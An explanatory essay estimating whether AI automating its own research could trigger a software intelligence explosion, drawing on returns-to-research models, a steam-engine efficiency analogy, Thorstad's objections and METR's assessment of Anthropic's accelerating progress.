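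Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow such an explosion. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, each doubling of the pace also requires training to take half as long. A developer can halve training time by using one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

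The delay is much greater if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simple models, software progress reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining. Retraining extends this to 16 months if the first training run takes 100 days, or 10 months if it takes 30 days. Real progress would reach some limit before infinity, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the cases.

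While the next model trains, companies can also keep improving the current one through post-training, better tools or more efficient code, and use it for research. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such improvements can go. If the improvements run out quickly, progress is again limited by the wait for a new model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

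The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has modelled how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, but thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it can start the postponed run with better methods. Amodei could still be right about the race, because a company that releases later can lose customers even if its research hardly slows.

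A shorter wait has a larger effect if it applies to every new model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

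| Wait | How often | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks before pretraining | once | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
| 14 days before use in AI research | every new model | 37 days, to superintelligence |
| 60 days before use in AI research | every new model | 126 days, to superintelligence |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the pattern is what we would expect from the relation between lag and doubling time. A waiting period lengthens the lag in every round, whereas a single delay affects only one. If all progress had to pass through new models, adding 14 days to a three-month lag would make each doubling take about 15 per cent longer. Gould and Bostock explain that even the 60-day wait causes a delay of only about four months, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

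These results come from a model, not from observations of what happened at Anthropic. They assume that research continues almost as well without the newest pretrained model. If the most important discoveries come only from frontier-scale runs, a six-week delay could set research back by much more than three days.

### An experiment that could settle it

Several researchers think better experiments would now do more to settle these questions than more theory. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. Trammell suggests giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and comparing their progress after a fixed time.

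The two designs would work best together. Researchers could vary the number of agents and the amount of computing for experiments separately, giving every group the same starting program and the same deadline. If adding agents made little difference with fixed computing but sped up progress when computing rose too, chips would be the limit. If adding agents stopped helping even when each had plenty of chips, they would have reached the parallelization limit. The deadline should be short because over a longer period the groups would also run out of easy improvements, which would slow progress for a different reason.

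The number of agents would have to vary enormously. With ten times as many agents, the earlier formula gives a pace 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 2.4 times as fast if it is −0.4, a difference that random variation could easily hide. With a thousand times as many, the pace would be 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 4.9 times as fast if it is −0.4. Anthropic's trial in April cost $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, running 1,000 agents for 100 hours would cost about $2.2 million, which a leading AI company could afford.

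The researchers would then have to retrain the winning designs at larger and larger scales to see whether gains found in small experiments last. They should include some of the losing designs, because a method that looks useless in a small model may work best in a large one. Ho and Whitfill point out that a test at frontier scale needs as much computing as a frontier training run, so very few organizations could run one. Those organizations could provide some of the evidence more cheaply by publishing how they divide their computing between experiments, training and AI researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues have asked.

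## Diminishing returns and whether each round speeds up the next

Growth can be fast without accelerating. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every five months since 2020, a very fast but roughly steady rate. British coal output grew slowly, but its growth accelerated, with the doubling time falling from 51 years to 33 and then to about 22.

A growing population and cheaper transport helped the coal industry grow. A software explosion would require AI to shorten its own doubling time without more people or more chips. Whether AI can do this depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much each one helps researchers find the next.

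### The ceiling on steam engines

The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that no engine can turn all of its heat into work. The limit depends only on the temperatures at which the engine takes in heat and gives it up. In modern form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero:

**maximum efficiency = 1 − (condenser temperature / steam temperature)**

Watt's engines used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure and about 105 °C. If the condenser was at 40 °C, the limit on efficiency was 1 − 313/378, or 17 per cent. Cornish engines later used steam at around 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure and about 142 °C, which raised the limit to 25 per cent.

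A pound of good coal releases about 10.9 million foot-pounds of heat, so an 84-pound bushel releases 915 million. Dividing an engine's duty by that figure gives its efficiency.

| Engine | Carnot limit | Duty (millions) | Efficiency | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Newcomen engine, Newcastle, 1769 | 16% | 5.6 | 0.6% | 4% |
| Watt engine, mature design | 17% | 26 | 2.8% | 17% |
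| Best Cornish engine, 1835 | 25% | 91.7 | 10% | 41% |

Engineers had achieved four doublings in work per bushel of coal since 1769. Even a perfect engine using the same steam would have done only about 2.5 times as much work per bushel as the best engine of 1835, a little over one more doubling. The engine itself was closer to its limit than the table suggests, because some heat went up the chimney. If the boiler lost a third of the coal's heat, the engine reached about 61 per cent of the limit.

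The average duty of engines barely changed after 1834, though it was only about a fifth of the limit. One likely reason is that each doubling of duty saved less coal than the one before. If a mine burned 1,600 tons of coal a year, the first doubling would save 800 tons, the second 400 and the fourth only 100.

Later engineers raised the limit by using hotter steam. At 600 °C, as in some modern power stations, it is 64 per cent. But hotter steam required stronger boilers and better steel, which a more efficient pumping engine did little to provide.

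### Why better engines did little for invention

A better engine helped invention only indirectly. Cheaper pumping made mines more profitable, and each new engine gave engineers something to learn from. But a better engine gave its inventor no more time to think, and doubling an engine's duty did not come close to doubling the number of engineers or the speed at which they worked.

Chan and colleagues argue that AI may contribute more to its own successor than past technologies did. Computer chips, for example, run the software that engineers use to design better chips, but people still do much of the designing. As AI takes over more tasks from researchers, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the work on the next.

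### When progress accelerates

Chan and colleagues model this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

**dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>**

Here *A* is the quality of the software, which they measure by its efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and *E* is research effort. The number β (beta) describes how much harder improvements get to find as *A* rises. The number λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

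**growth rate = E<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>**

If β is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, growth slows as *A* rises. Steam engineering was roughly in this position, because better engines did not increase the number of engineers. Growth stays steady only if E<sup>λ</sup> rises as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, so *A* doubles λ/β times each time *E* doubles. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, or *r*.

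Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* equals *A* multiplied by some constant *k*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

**growth rate = k<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>**

The growth rate rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* > 1. If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

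It is less clear that *E* keeps pace with *A* when the improvements make AI smarter and not just cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume it does, but call the assumption potentially questionable.

### Nine doublings in 17 months

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

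For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take:

**4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months**

By then the software would have doubled in efficiency nine times, a 512-fold gain, and progress would be more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If each doubling took 4.5 months, all nine would take well over three years.

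The example assumes that nothing else limits progress, and the result depends heavily on *r*. The next table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and sets β to 1.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 8.9 years | 29 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.4 years | 4.5 months |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 11 days |
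| 2.0 | half | 9 months | 6 hours |

The last row shows where the model stops being believable, since nobody could train and test a large model in six hours.

### How reliable the estimates of r are

Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third lies entirely above 1, so the data are consistent with either acceleration or slowdown in the other two.

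The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* stays at 1.39, each doubling takes about 82 per cent as long as the last, and progress takes about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, which could make their estimate of *r* too high or too low depending on how fast those fields grew. They also measured how efficiently developers train models, though the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently it runs them. Most estimates of *r* leave out post-training and better tools, so the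 true value could be higher.

The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. If some of the measured progress depended on that growth, *r* would be lower in the software loop than in the historical data.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only until they need more training compute than is available. Further algorithmic progress is then useless until developers get more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have focused on methods that suit large models because computing power was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs.

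### The 15 per cent threshold

Chan and colleagues' example starts after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or more chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Progress accelerates if:

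**r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1**

They set *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the last term to 6.5 because models gain about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of 2.72, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort.

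Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4<sup>1/16</sup> per point, or an increase of about 9 per cent.

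Even 9 per cent is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and labour is only part of research. If labour and experiments count equally, making people four times as productive only doubles research effort, which gives about 4 per cent a point.

The threshold also depends on *r*. It falls to about 11 per cent when *r* is 1.4, close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. When *r* is 1.9, their highest central estimate, the threshold is about 8 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough.

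The 9 per cent is an average, and the gain from the newest models is probably larger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In one comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 Claude models.

They also cite evidence of steep diminishing returns. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers declined much less, with each 1 per cent of speedup costing an estimated $2,500. So AI can be very productive at first but contribute little once it has found the easy improvements.

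### Faster optimization without broader ability

Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so in their model these can accelerate while broad capabilities keep improving at their old pace.

They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every field. Progress could then be rapid in software and mathematics, where results are easy to check, but slow elsewhere.

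Narrow progress could also slow itself down, because some kinds of optimization have limited room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip. The best Cornish engine had about as much room left to improve in 1835. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands, so software as a whole could have much more room.

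Narrow progress could also spread. For example, AI that optimizes training might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

### How an explosion would slow down

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Ord calls this *singular growth*, meaning that a quantity reaches infinity at a definite date, and doubts anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. The equation gives this result partly because it treats improvement as continuous, with no lag between rounds.

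Real loops have lags, and if no round can take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite, though it can still accelerate if the gain from each round keeps rising. Singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, requires the lag to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord gives the example of computers that design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years.

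Ord thinks it very unlikely that lags can shrink towards zero. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI shortens the lag, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as improvements run out. Suppose each round multiplies efficiency by 1.25, and AI cuts the lag from three months to one week but no further. The doubling time would fall from nine months to about three weeks and stay there.

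Progress might level off because of physical limits on chips, limits of neural networks, or a lack of data about some subjects. Any of these could stop an explosion far below the highest possible intelligence. But progress could be enormous before it stopped, just as engine duty doubled four times despite the ceiling.

Ord also warns that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will become singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. If monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then to 30, it would be accelerating, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued.

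### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on growth assumptions with too little support. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

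One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping up the growth in transistors per chip took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This example shows that diminishing returns are real, but not that they would stop a feedback loop. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, while yearly research effort doubled about four times, which implies an *r* of about 5. If chips could have done all the research, with effort rising in proportion to their power, progress would have accelerated. But Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which includes equipment as well as people, so the *r* for people's labour alone would be lower.

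Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in playing strength. Ord replies to such claims that the answer depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The loop depends on how much a smarter AI would contribute to research, which neither scale shows. The estimate of 9 per cent per ECI point is an attempt to measure this directly, but it is very rough.

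Thorstad also objects that progress will meet bottlenecks and physical limits. Physical limits must end any explosion eventually, but we can infer little from them about how soon. Bottlenecks are a more immediate problem, because a shortage of chips for experiments or the parallelization limit could slow progress long before physical limits do.

Thorstad criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for assuming that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing its successor. The objection is still strong because Chan and colleagues similarly assume that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. But their claim is more modest than the one Thorstad attacks, since AI research could become ten times faster for a year or two without producing anything orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

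### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI and compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace over the previous year and a half.

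| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4× |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4× may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3× or 3×. The scores come mostly from well-specified tasks, so they are better evidence about narrow capabilities than broad ones.

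The scores alone don't show what caused the faster pace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speedup. If that means 80 per cent of the extra pace, progress would be about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help and 1.9 times with it.

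Other causes seem to have mattered more in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for an unusually large jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview. The company credited the gains it could identify to human research and said it had confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. A human discovery can therefore produce a jump in test scores that looks like a feedback loop.

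The public can't check how METR separated these causes. METR reports that Anthropic redacted the assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or read the full version. The 80 per cent figure is therefore the judgement of informed outsiders, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

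*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version said that a factor of more than 2 was plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

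Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra summarizes as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. To meet it, the company has to observe or expect this pace, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than observed progress.

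### What doubling the pace requires

Cotra argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and AI mainly speeds up the algorithms. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 10× (Ho's estimate for all of training), algorithms would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace without faster growth in compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

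Researchers also need experiments. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and the computing doesn't grow any faster, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Diminishing returns increase the labour needed further, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, but METR guesses that doubling the pace takes a factor of only about 3.5.

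If the higher figures are right, AI's contribution has grown quickly since staff reported a fourfold gain. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15 per cent threshold if the newer models scored less than about eight points higher on the ECI. This is weak evidence that the loop has become self-sustaining, because the calculation assumes that the staff's reports are accurate and treats their productivity as if it were total research effort.

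Some commentators expect the speedup to continue. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation with compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and stresses that METR has found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far.

But a single doubling of the pace fits two explanations. AI may have given research a large one-time boost, as a new tool might, or each improvement may now be speeding up the next. Anthropic's computing power and staff also kept growing, so the doubling doesn't meet Cunningham and colleagues' test of acceleration without additional people or chips. A one-time boost would be a much less plausible explanation if a second assessment found that the pace had doubled again while computing power and staff grew no faster than before.
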